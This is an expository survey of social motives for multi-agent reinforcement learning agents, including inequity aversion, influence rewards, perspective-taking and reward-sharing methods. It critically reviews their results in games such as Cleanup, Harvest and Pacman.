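The Dictate game is modelled on the dictator game, in which one person decides how much of a sum of money to give another. Most people give between 10% and 50%. Fehr and Schmidt acknowledge that their formula fits these results badly, since it predicts that people with β above 0.5 give exactly half and those with β below 0.5 give nothing. In one experiment they cite, about 60% of people gave an amount in between. They propose fixing this with a guilt penalty that grows nonlinearly with the lead.

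### When agents are not equals

Inequity aversion treats a difference in reward as a sign that somebody is taking too much. Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, show how this goes wrong when agents have different opportunities. In one of their examples, two prisoners face these outcomes, in years of prison written as negative numbers. The second has a previous conviction that adds five years to every sentence:

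| | Second cooperates | Second defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First cooperates** | −1, −6 | −3, −5 |
| **First defects** | 0, −8 | −2, −7 |

If the first prisoner cooperates and the second defects, the first gets its worst outcome, −3, and the second gets its best, −5. Because −3 is still higher than −5, a standard inequity-averse agent in the first prisoner's place would incur a guilt penalty even though it was exploited.

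In a version of Harvest with ten agents, five earned 0.5 per apple and five earned 1.5. Under standard inequity aversion, the low earners received such heavy penalties for falling behind that they stopped moving, and the high earners collected the remaining apples. Fehr and Schmidt had predicted that people would also find it harder to sustain cooperation when a public good is worth much more to some of them than to others, because equality and efficiency then conflict.

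Demir and colleagues make three changes. They first rescale each agent's trace so that 0 is its lowest value so far and 1 is its highest. They then add a separate multiplier that can increase the penalties for agents whose actions affect the others more. Finally, agents no longer see everyone's trace. They see the current values of the agents in view and pass on the last values they heard for the rest.

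With these changes, both kinds of agent took part in the harvest and used their beams less. In this version, the beam removes its target from play for 25 steps. Exchanging information locally worked about as well as full access, though agents still have to report how well they are doing.

The rescaling has a drawback that the experiments don't address. It measures each agent only against its own past, so an agent at its best trace of 1 counts as equally well off as an agent at its best trace of 10. This is reasonable if the gap comes from harmless differences in how rewards are counted, but it hides inequality if the first agent has never had a fair share of the apples.

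### Without access to others' rewards

Mohamed and colleagues removed the need for such reports. Each agent learns a model of its own reward and uses it to predict what the others earn. It then builds the others' reward traces from these predictions and calculates the penalties as usual.

With this method, five agents in Cleanup collected a total of 1,353 apples, compared with 964 for inequity-averse agents that had access to the true rewards. The agent with the fewest apples collected 252 instead of 96, and all five did roughly equal shares of the eating and cleaning.

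The comparison doesn't show that predicted rewards work better than true ones, because the agents with predicted rewards also had a look-ahead, which the others lacked. The look-ahead counts both what another agent has already earned and what it can expect to earn from its current position. An agent estimates those future earnings by applying its own forecast of future reward to the other's next observation. The look-ahead roughly doubled the total for agents with predicted rewards, so without it they would have collected fewer apples than agents with true rewards.

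Traces understate how well cleaners are doing, and the look-ahead corrects this. An agent that has just cleaned the river has a low trace, even though apples will soon grow for it. An agent that has just eaten therefore appears far ahead of it and receives a guilt penalty. When Mohamed and colleagues made this penalty strong and used true rewards without the look-ahead, agents stopped eating. The earlier calculation shows how this can happen, since guilt accumulated over many steps can exceed the reward from an apple. The researchers therefore had to use a weak penalty, and the group produced less.

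The correction works only if agents can see the whole map. When Mohamed and colleagues limited each agent's view to the 15-by-15-square window that Hughes and colleagues had used, cooperation collapsed. The predicted rewards were as accurate as before, but the look-ahead estimated each agent's prospects from a different part of the map and so showed gaps between them that did not exist. Removing the look-ahead partly restored cooperation, and adding it to agents that had the true rewards ruined their cooperation too.

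The results agree with Hughes and colleagues that guilt suits Cleanup. With three agents and true rewards, tuning led to a guilt weight of 0.03 and no envy. But inequity aversion with true rewards scaled poorly. Seven agents collected 345 apples in total, compared with 820 for three agents. Mohamed and colleagues suspect this is because each agent in a larger group has more agents it can fall behind, though they have not tested the idea. The formula averages over the other agents, so adding agents doesn't by itself increase the penalty.

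Results in Harvest with seven agents were much worse than in the original experiments. Inequity-averse agents with true rewards ended with an average collective return of −1,935, equal to the penalty for about 38 hits with the fining beam. Some of these agents almost stopped harvesting and others fired at one another. The 95% interval, ±4,576 over eight runs, is so wide that the average is a poor guide to a typical run. Still, the result shows that envious agents can end up fighting instead of policing the harvest. Agents with predicted rewards and the look-ahead avoided this, probably because tuning had given them a weaker envy penalty. They collected 271 apples, compared with 211 for selfish agents, but the poorest got almost none.

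### Measuring guilt in people

These weights all come from trial and error. In *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, Mehta and Shah (2026) instead took a guilt weight from an experiment in which 40 people chose between a safe payment and a lottery, sometimes for a partner as well as themselves. They estimated how much less happy participants were after a partner's bad outcome when the participant had made the choice than when the partner had. This gave a weight of 1.118.

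They then trained two agents on a similar lottery, with a penalty for risky choices that left the partner with less than the lottery's average payoff. Agents with the measured weight chose the safe option 46% of the time, close to the 48% observed in people. Agents with a weight of 1 chose it 40% of the time, and those with a weight of 0.5 chose it 15% of the time.

The match is less convincing than it looks, because the standard error of the measured weight is 7.39. The data are compatible with a weight anywhere from about −13 to 16, including zero, which would mean no guilt. Mehta and Shah also trained each version with only one random seed. Their penalty applies to harm caused by an agent's choice, whereas Fehr and Schmidt's β applies to any lead, however the agent got it. For that reason, and because agents in Cleanup are penalized for the same lead over many steps, the weight can't simply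 replace the 0.05 used there.

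## Rewards for influencing other agents

Inequity aversion and fixed weights both require an agent to know or estimate other agents' rewards. Jaques and colleagues proposed a social motive that only requires an agent to predict its partners' behaviour. Their agents receive an intrinsic reward for actions that change what other agents do. The reward is the same whether the change helps or harms anyone. Even so, groups with this motive collected more apples than selfish groups in both Cleanup and Harvest.

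### Comparing an action with its alternatives

An agent's total reward is α times its extrinsic reward plus β times its influence on others. (These weights have nothing to do with envy and guilt.) In the basic version, one agent, the influencer, acts first, and its partner sees the action before responding. The influence reward takes four steps to calculate:

1. Take the influencer's actual action and look up how likely the partner is to respond with each of its own actions.
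2. Do the same for actions that the influencer could have taken instead. Everything else, including the partner's view and memory, stays as it was.
3. Average all these responses, weighting each by how likely the influencer was to take the action that leads to it. This gives the partner's behaviour if it ignored the influencer.
4. Measure how far the partner's response to the actual action diverges from the averaged response.

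If there are several partners, the influencer receives the sum. The usual measure in step 4 is the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

Σ p(b | a) · ln(p(b | a) / p(b))

where a is the influencer's action, p(b | a) is the probability that the partner responds with b, p(b) is the averaged probability, and the sum covers all the partner's actions.

Suppose an influencer in Cleanup either moves or stands still, and its partner either goes to the apple field or stays at the river. The partner goes to the field with probability 0.9 if the influencer moves and 0.3 if it stands still. If the influencer is equally likely to do either, the partner's averaged probability of going is 0.6. The influencer's reward for moving is then

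0.9 · ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.4) = 0.23

and the same calculation gives 0.18 for standing still. The rewards change with the influencer's own habits:

| Chance that the influencer moves | Partner's averaged chance of going | Reward for moving | Reward for standing still | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| 0.8 | 0.78 | 0.05 | 0.52 | 0.14 |

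The influencer gets more reward for its rarer action, because the partner's response to that action differs more from the partner's average response. An influencer that always moved would get no reward, because the partner's actual and average responses would be identical. The reward therefore favours agents that vary their behaviour in ways that others react to.

The last column is the mutual information between the two agents' actions, which measures how much knowing one action reduces uncertainty about the other. Jaques and colleagues prove that the influence reward equals this quantity on average. They reward the divergence for each action so that the agent can tell which of its actions had an effect. Researchers had already used a similar reward, called empowerment, for single agents. Empowerment is the mutual information between an agent's actions and the future state of its surroundings,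 so the influence reward amounts to empowerment over another agent's actions.

### An influencer that signals apples

Jaques and colleagues first tested the basic version in groups of five. During training, the program calculated influence by reading the partners' policies directly. All influencers had to act first, so they could affect only agents without the motive. One influencer worked best in Cleanup and three in Harvest.

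The researchers compared these groups with selfish agents and with agents that could see one another's actions but weren't rewarded for influence. Seeing actions raised the collective return, and adding the influence reward eventually raised it significantly further. In Harvest, the return reached 1,073 with the influence reward, compared with 485 for selfish agents. In the best Cleanup setting, the partners were also rewarded for responding to the influencer, so the gain there doesn't come from one agent's motive alone.

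Jaques and colleagues looked at high-scoring runs to find out how influence helped. In one run of Cleanup, the other agents wandered while waiting for apples to grow, but the influencer moved only when it was going after an apple. An agent that couldn't see the apples could therefore tell from the influencer's movement that there were some. In another episode, an agent had been cleaning the river and couldn't see whether apples had appeared. The influencer could see the field and did not move towards it, so the cleaner could tell that there were none yet.

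Jaques and colleagues compare this signaling to the dance that honeybees use to tell each other where food is. The example shows how an influencer can be useful without giving anything up. But it comes from a few selected episodes, so it isn't clear how much of the group's gain came from such signals.

### Influence through messages

In the next experiment, each agent also sent one symbol per step, which the others received on the following step. There were nine symbols in the best Cleanup setting and seven in Harvest, and they had no meaning at the start. One part of each agent's network chose its movements and learned only from extrinsic reward. Another part chose the symbols and could also learn from the influence reward, which was calculated from the agent's previous message instead of its action.

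Agents with the influence reward learned faster than agents with only the channel, and they had higher returns for most of training. In Cleanup, the best results came from training the symbols on influence alone. Agents with the reward also used their symbols more consistently, so each symbol more often accompanied the same action by the sender.

Messages and listeners' next actions were closely linked only at moments of high influence, and influence was above its average on fewer than 10% of steps. Jaques and colleagues conclude that listeners respond when a message is useful and ignore it otherwise. The close link is partly expected, though, because influence measures how much a message changes the listener's action.

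*On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (2019) points out another weakness in their measure of this link. The measure detects a message only if the message changes the listener's action in the same way regardless of context. If a symbol means "go to the apples", some listeners should turn left and others right, so the measure may find no link. The selfish agents' low scores therefore don't prove that they ignored messages.

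Jaques and colleagues also sampled 100 combinations of settings and random seeds for the two games and found that agents that responded more to messages tended to earn more reward. The correlation was 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. This is consistent with the messages carrying useful information, but it doesn't show that listening caused the higher reward, because an agent that learns well for some other reason might both earn more and make better use of messages.

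A reward for influential messages may also fail to get communication started. If the listener ignores every symbol, no symbol has any influence and the speaker has nothing to learn from. *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues, 2019) tested this in a game where two agents each see a handwritten digit. The speaker sends one of 20 symbols, and both agents get a reward if the listener names the sum of the digits. None of the runs with an influence reward succeeded, compared with 88% of runs with a training signal that pushed the listener to react to messages and 98% of runs with one that pushed the speaker to send different symbols in different situations. The two agents had identical interests in this game, so a conflict of interest can't explain the failure.

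### Predicting the others

In the last of the three main experiments, agents no longer had access to one another's policies. Each agent instead trained a second network to predict the others' next actions from its own view and everyone's previous actions. It used these predictions to estimate how its partners would have responded if it had acted differently, and based its reward on that estimate. Because the calculation now compared one step with the next, every agent could influence every other.

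An agent received the reward only for influencing agents it could see, because its predictions about those out of view were less accurate. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that this may encourage agents to stay close together.

Agents that learned to predict others but got no reward for influence did better than ordinary selfish agents, probably because prediction taught their networks to pick up useful information. Adding the influence reward raised the return further. This version had the highest return of the three in Cleanup, at 392, but the lowest in Harvest. None of the versions beat the inequity-averse agents of Hughes and colleagues in both games.

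This version is the most practical of the three because agents can often observe others' actions but not their rewards. Unlike homeostatic coupling, an influence reward doesn't depend on a partner's internal state, so it doesn't reflect whether the partner is in need or doing well.

### Opening the box

Jaques and colleagues built a game, Box Trapped, to check that the influence reward worked as intended. One agent starts in a closed box. The other can open the box with a special action or eat apples, which never run out. After training, a selfish agent never opened the box. An agent with the influence reward opened it in 88% of runs, usually within the first few steps, and its influence reward rose sharply when it did so.

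The agent is rewarded for letting its partner out of the box because the partner then acts differently. The reward doesn't depend on the partner's welfare, even though the act looks like a rescue. If the partner started outside and the agent could lock it in, the reward could favour doing so, since that might change the partner's behaviour just as much. Running this reversed version of the game would be a simple way to check.

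A coupled agent would have a reason to open the box only if its partner was hungry and could find food outside, while an influencer would have one even if the partner had eaten enough or faced a hazard outside. The influencer gives up very little by opening the box in this game, because it takes one action and the partner can't use up the influencer's apples. Like the grid in Yoshida and Man's experiments, the game doesn't show what the agent would do if helping meant giving up a lot.

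### Influence that harms

The main objection to the influence reward is that an agent can influence others in uncooperative ways. Jaques and colleagues raise this objection and add that the effect may depend on the task and on the weight of the influence reward relative to extrinsic reward. In the earlier example, the influence reward would be the same if the partner fled from the influencer with probability 0.9 instead of going to the apple field.

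The influence reward could support intimidation, since agents in Cleanup and Harvest can fine each other with a beam. In the version with learned predictions, the best weight on influence in Harvest was about 2.5. Firing the beam loses an agent 1 point, so if extrinsic reward counts in full, firing raises the agent's total reward whenever it brings an influence of more than 0.4, which is less than the largest values in the table. However, the high returns suggest that intimidation was not common. Jaques and colleagues also mention an earlier project that used a similar quantity, rewarding a video game opponent for control over the player's next state. In practice, the opponent mostly stayed near the player.

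They argue that messages don't have this problem. A listener can ignore a message, and because its movements are trained only on extrinsic reward, it should learn to respond only when doing so brings it more reward. So a speaker has to send something useful to influence it. Lying doesn't help, because listeners learn to ignore unreliable speakers.

Jaques and colleagues point out that the argument depends on agents meeting repeatedly. In a single encounter, a speaker could mislead a listener without losing later influence. The argument also doesn't cover physical actions that a partner can't ignore, such as blocking a path or firing a beam.

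Even a truthful message between agents that meet often can harm the group. In Harvest, a speaker could gain influence by telling its neighbour where the last apple of a patch is. The neighbour would earn a point by eating it, so it would learn to listen, but the patch would never grow back. The argument shows at most that influential messages benefit the listener, and in a social dilemma, an action that benefits one agent may harm the others more than it helps that agent.

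### Attempts to reproduce the results

Jaques and colleagues ran comparable searches over many settings for the influence agents and the baselines. Their main results use the best setting for each method, with five random seeds. The influence agents also outperformed the baselines when the researchers averaged over each method's five best settings, and when they multiplied the group's return by a measure of equality. The best weight on influence ranged from 0.15 for basic influence in Cleanup to 4.8 for messages in Harvest.

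Vinitsky, Jaques and colleagues (2019) released code for both games and for the agent that learns to predict others, under the name *Sequential Social Dilemma Games*. The documentation shows results only for PPO with untuned settings, and it lists A3C, the algorithm used in the original experiments, as untested.

Hugo Heemskerk, who later worked on this code, tried to speed up learning by combining two kinds of intrinsic reward, curiosity and empowerment. Heemskerk's master's thesis, *Social curiosity in deep multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2020), compares several kinds of agent with and without intrinsic rewards in Cleanup and Harvest. With PPO, Heemskerk found no conclusive evidence that the rewards made a difference, and PPO did not succeed in Harvest at all. The thesis acknowledges that these results are for untuned settings only. Because the best weights vary so much, the results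 are weak evidence about whether a tuned influence reward works.

A later comparison, *From Centralized to Self-Supervised* (Xiang, Cross and colleagues, 2023), did tune each method's settings, and it gave the influence reward to all five agents in a group. In Cleanup, influence improved only marginally on selfish PPO. It did about as well as curiosity, a reward for reaching situations that the agent predicts badly. Groups whose members had different Social Value Orientations did much better than groups with the influence or curiosity reward. In Harvest, most methods had similar returns.

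However, Xiang and colleagues trained for only one million steps, whereas Jaques and colleagues raised the weight on influence gradually over 20 million to 350 million. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2021), which uses the influence reward as a baseline, gives 100 million steps as typical for that reward and about 5 million for its own method. The comparison by Xiang and colleagues is good evidence that the influence reward doesn't produce cooperation quickly, but it can't rule out a benefit later in training.

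The similar result for curiosity raises a further doubt about the original experiments, whose main baselines had no intrinsic reward. Some of the gain might therefore come from having *any* extra reward that keeps agents trying new things until they find the extrinsic one. Training influence and curiosity agents side by side for 100 million steps would test this.

### Rewarding only useful influence

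Several later methods still reward influence but try to exclude the harmful kind. Jaques and colleagues had suggested that an agent could do this by simulating how its actions affect another agent's expected future reward. They describe this as a form of empathy.

Fayad and Ibrahim (2021) describe a related method in *Influence-Based Reinforcement Learning for Intrinsically-Motivated Agents*. A learning agent forecasts its future reward and repeatedly corrects the forecast towards a target based on newer experience. The influencer learns to act in ways that narrow the gap between its teammates' forecasts and these targets. Fayad and Ibrahim expect this to help teammates reach their goals faster, although a narrow gap strictly means only that the forecasts are consistent with experience, and an agent can correctly forecast a low reward.

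In one test, two agents had to push a heavy box to a wall together. The new method scored 147 on average and the original influence reward scored 87, but scores varied widely between runs. In another test, both agents had to get into a room whose door opened with switches. They succeeded 68% of the time with the new method and 25% with the original reward. The new method also rewards agents for trying unfamiliar combinations of actions, so its better definition of influence may not explain all of the improvement.

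*PIMAEX* (Kölle, Tochtermann and colleagues, 2025) has each agent reward its peers for influencing it in ways that lead it to discover new situations. This reward uses influence to encourage exploration, but it doesn't by itself give agents a reason to share or to clean.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, check directly whether the team benefits. They also look further ahead, because an action such as stepping out of a teammate's way may have no visible effect until several steps later. A learned model of the environment predicts what happens to the teammates after the agent's actual action and after 64 alternatives. The more these futures differ, the higher the agent's influence score. The method then multiplies the score by a gate between 0 and 1, which rises with the team's advantage on that step:

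team reward + γ · (forecast after the step) − (forecast before the step)

Here the forecast is the team's expected future reward. If things turn out worse for the team than expected, the gate reduces the reward for influence. Yu and colleagues tested the two changes separately, in a pursuit game called Predator Prey and on three maps of the video game StarCraft:

| Version | Predator Prey return | StarCraft wins |
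|---|---|---|
| Full method | 57.6 | 88.8% |
| Without the gate | 47.3 | 84.4% |
| Looking only one step ahead | 41.8 | 82.5% |

The same learning algorithm without an influence reward won 75.6% of the StarCraft games, so the influence reward helped even without the gate. Looking ahead mattered more than the gate, and the best horizon was three steps. At ten steps, the model's errors were so large that its predictions no longer distinguished influential actions from others, and agents won only 68.2% of their games, fewer than without the reward.

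The gate is hard to transfer to a social dilemma. In these tests the whole team shares one reward, so an improvement for one agent is an improvement for all, but in Cleanup each agent earns its own apples. A gate based on the group's total would require everyone's rewards, which the influence reward was meant to do without. A gate based on the influencer's own reward could reward it for driving others away from the apples. The gate is also the same for all agents on a given step, so an agent that hinders a teammate can still collect its reward if another agent makes the step a success.

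In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026), agents maximise control over future states rather than influence over others. The designer chooses whose control counts, which makes an agent selfish or altruistic. An agent that maximised its partner's control would have a reason to open the box in Box Trapped, since a free partner can reach more places, and no reason to lock the partner in. But it would also value giving more options to a partner that already had plenty to eat, so even this motive tracks need less closely than a drive does.

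## Sympathy modelled from the agent's own viewpoint

An agent needs some measure of how its partner is doing in order to respond to it. Coupled and inequity-averse agents usually get this measure from the simulation, while the original influence reward doesn't use one. In other work, agents form the measure themselves. An agent can estimate the reward it would expect in the partner's place, or infer the partner's goals from the partner's actions.

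### Trading places

*Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman, 2019) presents an agent meant to avoid harming bystanders that the designer's reward leaves out, such as a cat in the path of a cleaning robot. The agent first learns a selfish Q-function, which estimates its total future reward for taking a given action in a given state. After each action, it imagines the next state with its own position and the other agent's swapped. It uses the highest Q-value in this swapped state as its estimate of how well the other agent is doing.

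A second network learns the empathic value of each action, with the target

β · (reward + γ · best Q in the actual next state) + (1 − β) · γ · best Q in the swapped next state

The agent then chooses the action with the highest empathic value. Here β stands for selfishness, not guilt. At β = 1 the agent is an ordinary Q-learner, and at β = 0 it considers only what it believes to be the other agent's interest.

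Both Q-values in the target come from the selfish network, so the agent evaluates each action as if it would behave selfishly from then on. This should be enough to avoid harm that depends on a single move, but it may not produce help that takes many steps. In Yoshida and Man's grid, for example, picking up food doesn't help the partner until the agent delivers it several steps later, so the agent might never start.

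In the first of two tests, a robot shares a room with a cat that moves at random. The robot earns 1 point per step for up to 500 steps. If the two collide, whichever was above or to the right harms the other. The episode ends if the robot is harmed, but a harmed cat leaves the room, which removes the only danger to the robot. Selfish robots harmed the cat most often and survived longest. Less selfish robots learned more slowly but eventually survived without harming the cat. The swap works well here because the robot has learned from its own collisions what happens to whoever is in the cat's position.

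In the second test, a robot and a randomly moving human collect nine batteries. An agent's first battery is worth 1 point, and each further one is worth 0.1 less. If the robot takes six and the human three, they earn 4.5 and 2.7 points. Bussmann and colleagues measure equality as twice the smaller amount divided by the total, which gives 0.75 for this split and 0.92 for five and four. Equality was highest at β = 0.5, and at 0.25 the robot took fewer batteries than the human. Because the state includes how many batteries each has, the robot can evaluate the situation as if it had the human's smaller pile, to which another battery would add more value. The falling value of batteries has much the same effect as the curve of a homeostatic drive.

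### When the other wants something else

When the learner imagines itself in another agent's place, it assumes that the other agent wants what it wants. Bussmann and colleagues point out that a robot may earn reward for plugging itself into a wall socket, but a cat gains nothing from it. A robot that swapped places with the cat might therefore leave the socket free for the cat. They suggest that agents generalise some rewards more widely than others, since physical damage is bad for almost anything with a body. An agent could also learn from its mistakes if others could signal when it had hurt them.

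Yoshida and Man's self-decoder assumes that both agents express hunger alike, but not that they like the same food. If the partner ate something the agent had no use for, the partner's expression would still show its hunger falling, and the agent could learn to bring it more of that food. With the swap, the agent would judge that food worthless. The swap doesn't depend on expressions, though, so it would still work for a partner that has the same wants but expresses them differently.

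Mohamed and colleagues, whose agents predict others' rewards using a model of their own, tested a milder mismatch in Cleanup, with two of five agents valuing an apple at 2 points and the others at 1. Groups that used predicted rewards still cooperated, and they shared the returns more evenly than groups that used the true rewards. But under every method, the agents that valued apples more ate about as many as the rest. Since the difference in value had little effect on how many apples each agent ate even when agents used the true rewards, the test shows little about how much harm a wrong estimate can do.

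An agent also needs the relevant experience before it can recognise another's good fortune. In Escape Room, another of the paper's games, each of five agents chooses at every step to stay put, pull a lever or stand at a door. Pulling the lever loses 1 point. If at least three agents pull it together, the door opens and each agent standing there gets 10. The best possible total is 17, but selfish agents never learn to pull the lever, so they earn nothing. An agent that has been through the open door knows the reward for leaving, so it can value another agent's exit. Two versions of the method reached 17, but the same agents lost points by pulling the lever in every episode. When agents kept a record of everyone's predicted earnings across episodes, they shared the loss, but the group's return fell well short of the best total.

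One of the two successful versions uses the estimates to decide how strongly to reinforce each action, without changing the agent's reward. An action gets more credit when the other agents then do better than the agent had forecast. In Harvest, agents trained this way earned twice the collective return of selfish agents. In Cleanup, the method also kept working when agents saw only part of the map, a restriction that had ruined cooperation among inequity-averse agents with the look-ahead. It works less well in larger groups because it averages over all the other agents, which dilutes an action's effect on any one of them.

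### Inferring wants from behaviour

Senadeera, Karimpanal and colleagues (2022), in *Sympathy-based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, drop the assumption that both agents want the same things. Their learner shares a game with another agent whose policy is fixed, and infers that agent's rewards from its actions. This is known as inverse reinforcement learning, and here it has four steps:

1. A network learns to predict the other agent's actions. The scores it gives to the possible actions serve as that agent's Q-values.
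2. For each observed action, the learner takes the Q-value and subtracts γ times the best Q-value in the next state. The difference is the estimated reward for that step.
3. The learner fits a weight to each type of event, such as eating a pellet, so that the weights reproduce these rewards.
4. It rescales the weights so that their total size matches that of its own.

The learner's sympathetic reward is β times its own reward plus (1 − β) times the inferred one. Unlike in the previous method, β changes with every action:

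β = 1 / (1 + e^(−cρ))

Here ρ is the other agent's prospects after the action minus the learner's own, divided by the largest such gap that any available action could have produced. If the other agent comes out better, β rises and the learner becomes more selfish, while β falls if the other comes out worse. The designer sets c, which controls how sharply β changes, and Senadeera and colleagues recommend a value of 1.

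They tested the method in Pacman, where the learner eats pellets while a ghost chases it. After eating a special pellet, Pacman can harm the ghost for a while. These are Pacman's own rewards and the ones it inferred for the ghost in the smallest maze:

| Event | Pacman's reward | Inferred reward for the ghost |
|---|---|---|
| Pacman eats a pellet | 10 | −29 |
| Pacman wins | 100 | −14 |
| Pacman harms the ghost | 50 | −290 |
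| The ghost kills Pacman | −500 | 28 |
| A step passes | −1 | −257 |

β averaged 0.27 when Pacman harmed the ghost, so the sympathetic reward for doing so was about −198. When the ghost killed Pacman, β averaged 0.86, so Pacman gave little weight to the ghost's gain. At c = 1, β should never exceed 0.73, because ρ is at most 1. The learner's model of what its other actions would have led to was probably inaccurate in these situations.

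Sympathetic Pacman harmed the ghost less often than selfish Pacman and also won more often. Senadeera and colleagues suspect that always avoiding the ghost is easier to learn. But it isn't clear how much the changing weight contributed. With the rewards in the table, harming the ghost brings a negative reward at any fixed β below about 0.85. Some fixed weights did combine frequent wins with little harm, and the method's main advantage is that nobody has to find such a weight in advance.

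The inferred penalty of 257 for each passing step is implausible. It gives Pacman a strong reason to end the game quickly, by winning or by dying. Inverse reinforcement learning is prone to such errors, since an agent may walk from A to B because it likes B or because it dislikes A.

The same problem appeared in a task where only the learner could open a door, and lost 1 point by doing so. In one layout, the door stood between the other agent and all its pellets, and the learner inferred that an open door was worth 10.8 to the other agent. In another, the door blocked only one pellet, and the inferred value was −2.3. The learner still usually opened the door, because it had correctly inferred that pellets rewarded the other agent, but it did so slightly less often.

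### Translating one agent's goals into another's

In 2024, Senadeera, Karimpanal George and colleagues combined the two approaches in *EMOTE*. They assumed that the other agent has goals like the learner's but attached to different things. For example, someone who loves chocolate and dislikes liquorice can understand a liquorice lover by imagining chocolate in place of the liquorice.

A network redraws what the other agent sees, changing as little as possible, until the learner's own best action in the redrawn scene matches what the other agent did. It might, for example, give the other's pellets the colour of the learner's. The learner then uses its own Q-function to value that scene. These are the rates at which agents opened a door for another or harmed it in four new games, with the range for two versions of EMOTE:

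| Game | Selfish | 2022 method | EMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping 1: door opened | 0.44 | 0.99 | 0.83 to 0.99 |
| Helping 2: door opened | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.38 to 0.40 |
| Conflict 1: other harmed | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.17 to 0.24 |
| Conflict 2: other harmed | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.10 to 0.12 |

Many of the margins of error are around 0.1 to 0.15, so EMOTE was clearly better than the 2022 method only in the first conflict game. In the second conflict game, sympathy made the learner less successful. Selfish agents won 73% of games, compared with 44% to 47% for EMOTE and 31% for the 2022 method.

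Senadeera and colleagues acknowledge that the translation fails when one agent's goals have no counterpart in the other's, as when one collects objects and the other explores. The translation also assumes that the other agent values its goals roughly as much as the learner values its own, so it can't show when one of them has much more at stake.

### Paying co-players for their help

*Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (Kong, Huang and colleagues, 2024) introduces LASE, a method in which each agent estimates how much each co-player's latest action helped the agent itself. The agent gives that co-player a corresponding share of its reward and learns from the remainder plus any gifts it receives. Gifts redistribute reward without changing the group's total.

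The share for one co-player in a group of N is

(Q for what everyone did − Q expected from this co-player) / ((N − 1) · (highest Q − lowest Q))

where Q is the agent's estimate of its own future extrinsic reward. To get the expected Q, the agent goes through the co-player's possible actions while holding everyone else's fixed, and weights each by how likely the co-player was to take it. The highest and lowest Q come from the same set of actions. Jaques and colleagues' influence reward also compares an action with its alternatives, but there the agent varies its own action and looks at the effect on its partner.

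The agent can't see its co-player's policy or view, so it has to guess both. One network turns the agent's view into an imagined view from the co-player's position. A second network, which has learned how to act from the agent's own rewards, predicts the co-player's action from that view. The agent improves the imagined view by comparing these predictions with the co-player's actual moves.

Suppose one of four agents in Cleanup estimates its future reward at 8 if a co-player cleans, 4 if the co-player stands still and 2 if it eats the apples. The agent expects these actions with probabilities of 25%, 25% and 50%, so the expected Q is 4. If the co-player cleans, it receives (8 − 4) / (3 × 6), or 22%, of the agent's reward on that step. If it stands still, it gets nothing. If it eats, the formula gives −11%, which would mean taking reward from the co-player. Kong and colleagues set negative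 values to zero because taking reward from an uncooperative agent would complicate the interaction, so a LASE agent can only penalize a co-player by withholding gifts.

The factor N − 1 limits each gift to 1/(N − 1), here a third, so an agent never gives away more than it has. A co-player gets this maximum only if it takes the most helpful action when the agent was certain it would take the least helpful one.

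Reliable helpers therefore get very little. If the agent in the example had expected cleaning with 90% probability and the other two actions with 5% each, the cleaner's gift would fall from 22% to about 3%. In a two-player game like the Prisoner's Dilemma, the gift for cooperating is 1 minus the predicted probability of cooperation, so a partner predicted to cooperate with certainty gets nothing for doing so.

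As cooperation spreads, the gifts shrink and defection becomes tempting again. Kong and colleagues derive a learning rule for two such agents. With the payoffs from their experiment (R = 1, S = −0.2, T = 1.2 and P = 0), the rule pushes two identical agents towards cooperation in proportion to 1 − 1.2θ, where θ is the probability of cooperating, so cooperation should settle at about 83%. In the experiment, where agents could also respond to the previous round, cooperation reached about 93%.

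### LASE in five games

Besides the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, Kong and colleagues used four games on small grids:

| Game | Agents | Rules | Result with LASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coingame | 2 | Any coin gives 1 point, but taking one of the other's colour makes the other lose 2 | Avoided mutual defection |
| Cleanup | 4 | Agents must walk onto waste to clean it, and have no beams | Avoided mutual defection |
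| Stag Hunt | 4 | A hare gives 1 point; a stag takes at least two hunters, who share 10 | Close to the maximum total of 20 |
| Snowdrift | 4 | Clearing one of six drifts gives everyone 6 points, but the agent that clears it loses 4 | Close to the maximum total of 120 |

Agents trained with LASE earned a higher collective return than those trained with inequity aversion, the influence reward or LIO, an earlier method that learns how to reward others. Agents trained directly on the group's total return did even better in Coingame, Cleanup and Snowdrift, but worse in the Stag Hunt, where an agent leaves the game after its first catch and so misses any later group reward. These agents tended to put off hunting until it was too late to find a partner.

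In a larger version of Cleanup with eight agents, LASE scored 56.5, compared with 20.8 for inequity aversion, 3.5 for the influence reward and 0.1 for selfish agents. In a larger Snowdrift game, LASE scored only slightly higher than inequity aversion (232.6 against 227.8).

Perspective taking contributed less to these returns than one might expect, since returns fell only somewhat when Kong and colleagues replaced the predictions with the assumption that co-players choose at random. The main difference was that agents gave away more. In Cleanup, the average gift weight rose from 0.346 to 0.457, and equality fell from 0.802 to 0.685 on a scale where 1 means equal rewards.

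Agents trained on the group's total reward scored 0.496 on equality in Cleanup, compared with 0.802 for LASE. But in the LASE run that the paper examines in detail, one agent did all the cleaning and ate no apples. It received the largest gifts, which narrowed the gap between it and the others. Without gifts, equality in that run would have been at most 0.75, even if the other three had eaten equal amounts. The published 0.802 therefore presumably includes gifts, although they bring the cleaner no apples. Selfish agents scored 0.824, slightly more than LASE, because they all earned next to nothing.

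### Unfriendly co-players

Kong and colleagues also placed a single LASE agent in Cleanup with three agents that followed fixed rules. One always cleaned, one always went for apples and one acted at random. The LASE agent gave the largest gifts to the cleaner, the next largest to the random agent and the smallest to the apple picker.

In a second test, the LASE agent played with three selfish learners for 30,000 episodes. Its gifts led one of them to start cleaning, while the LASE agent and the other two collected apples. Four selfish learners without a LASE agent earned almost nothing. Replacing the LASE agent with one trained to maximise the group's total gave a similar collective return, but the replacement did all the cleaning and earned no reward.

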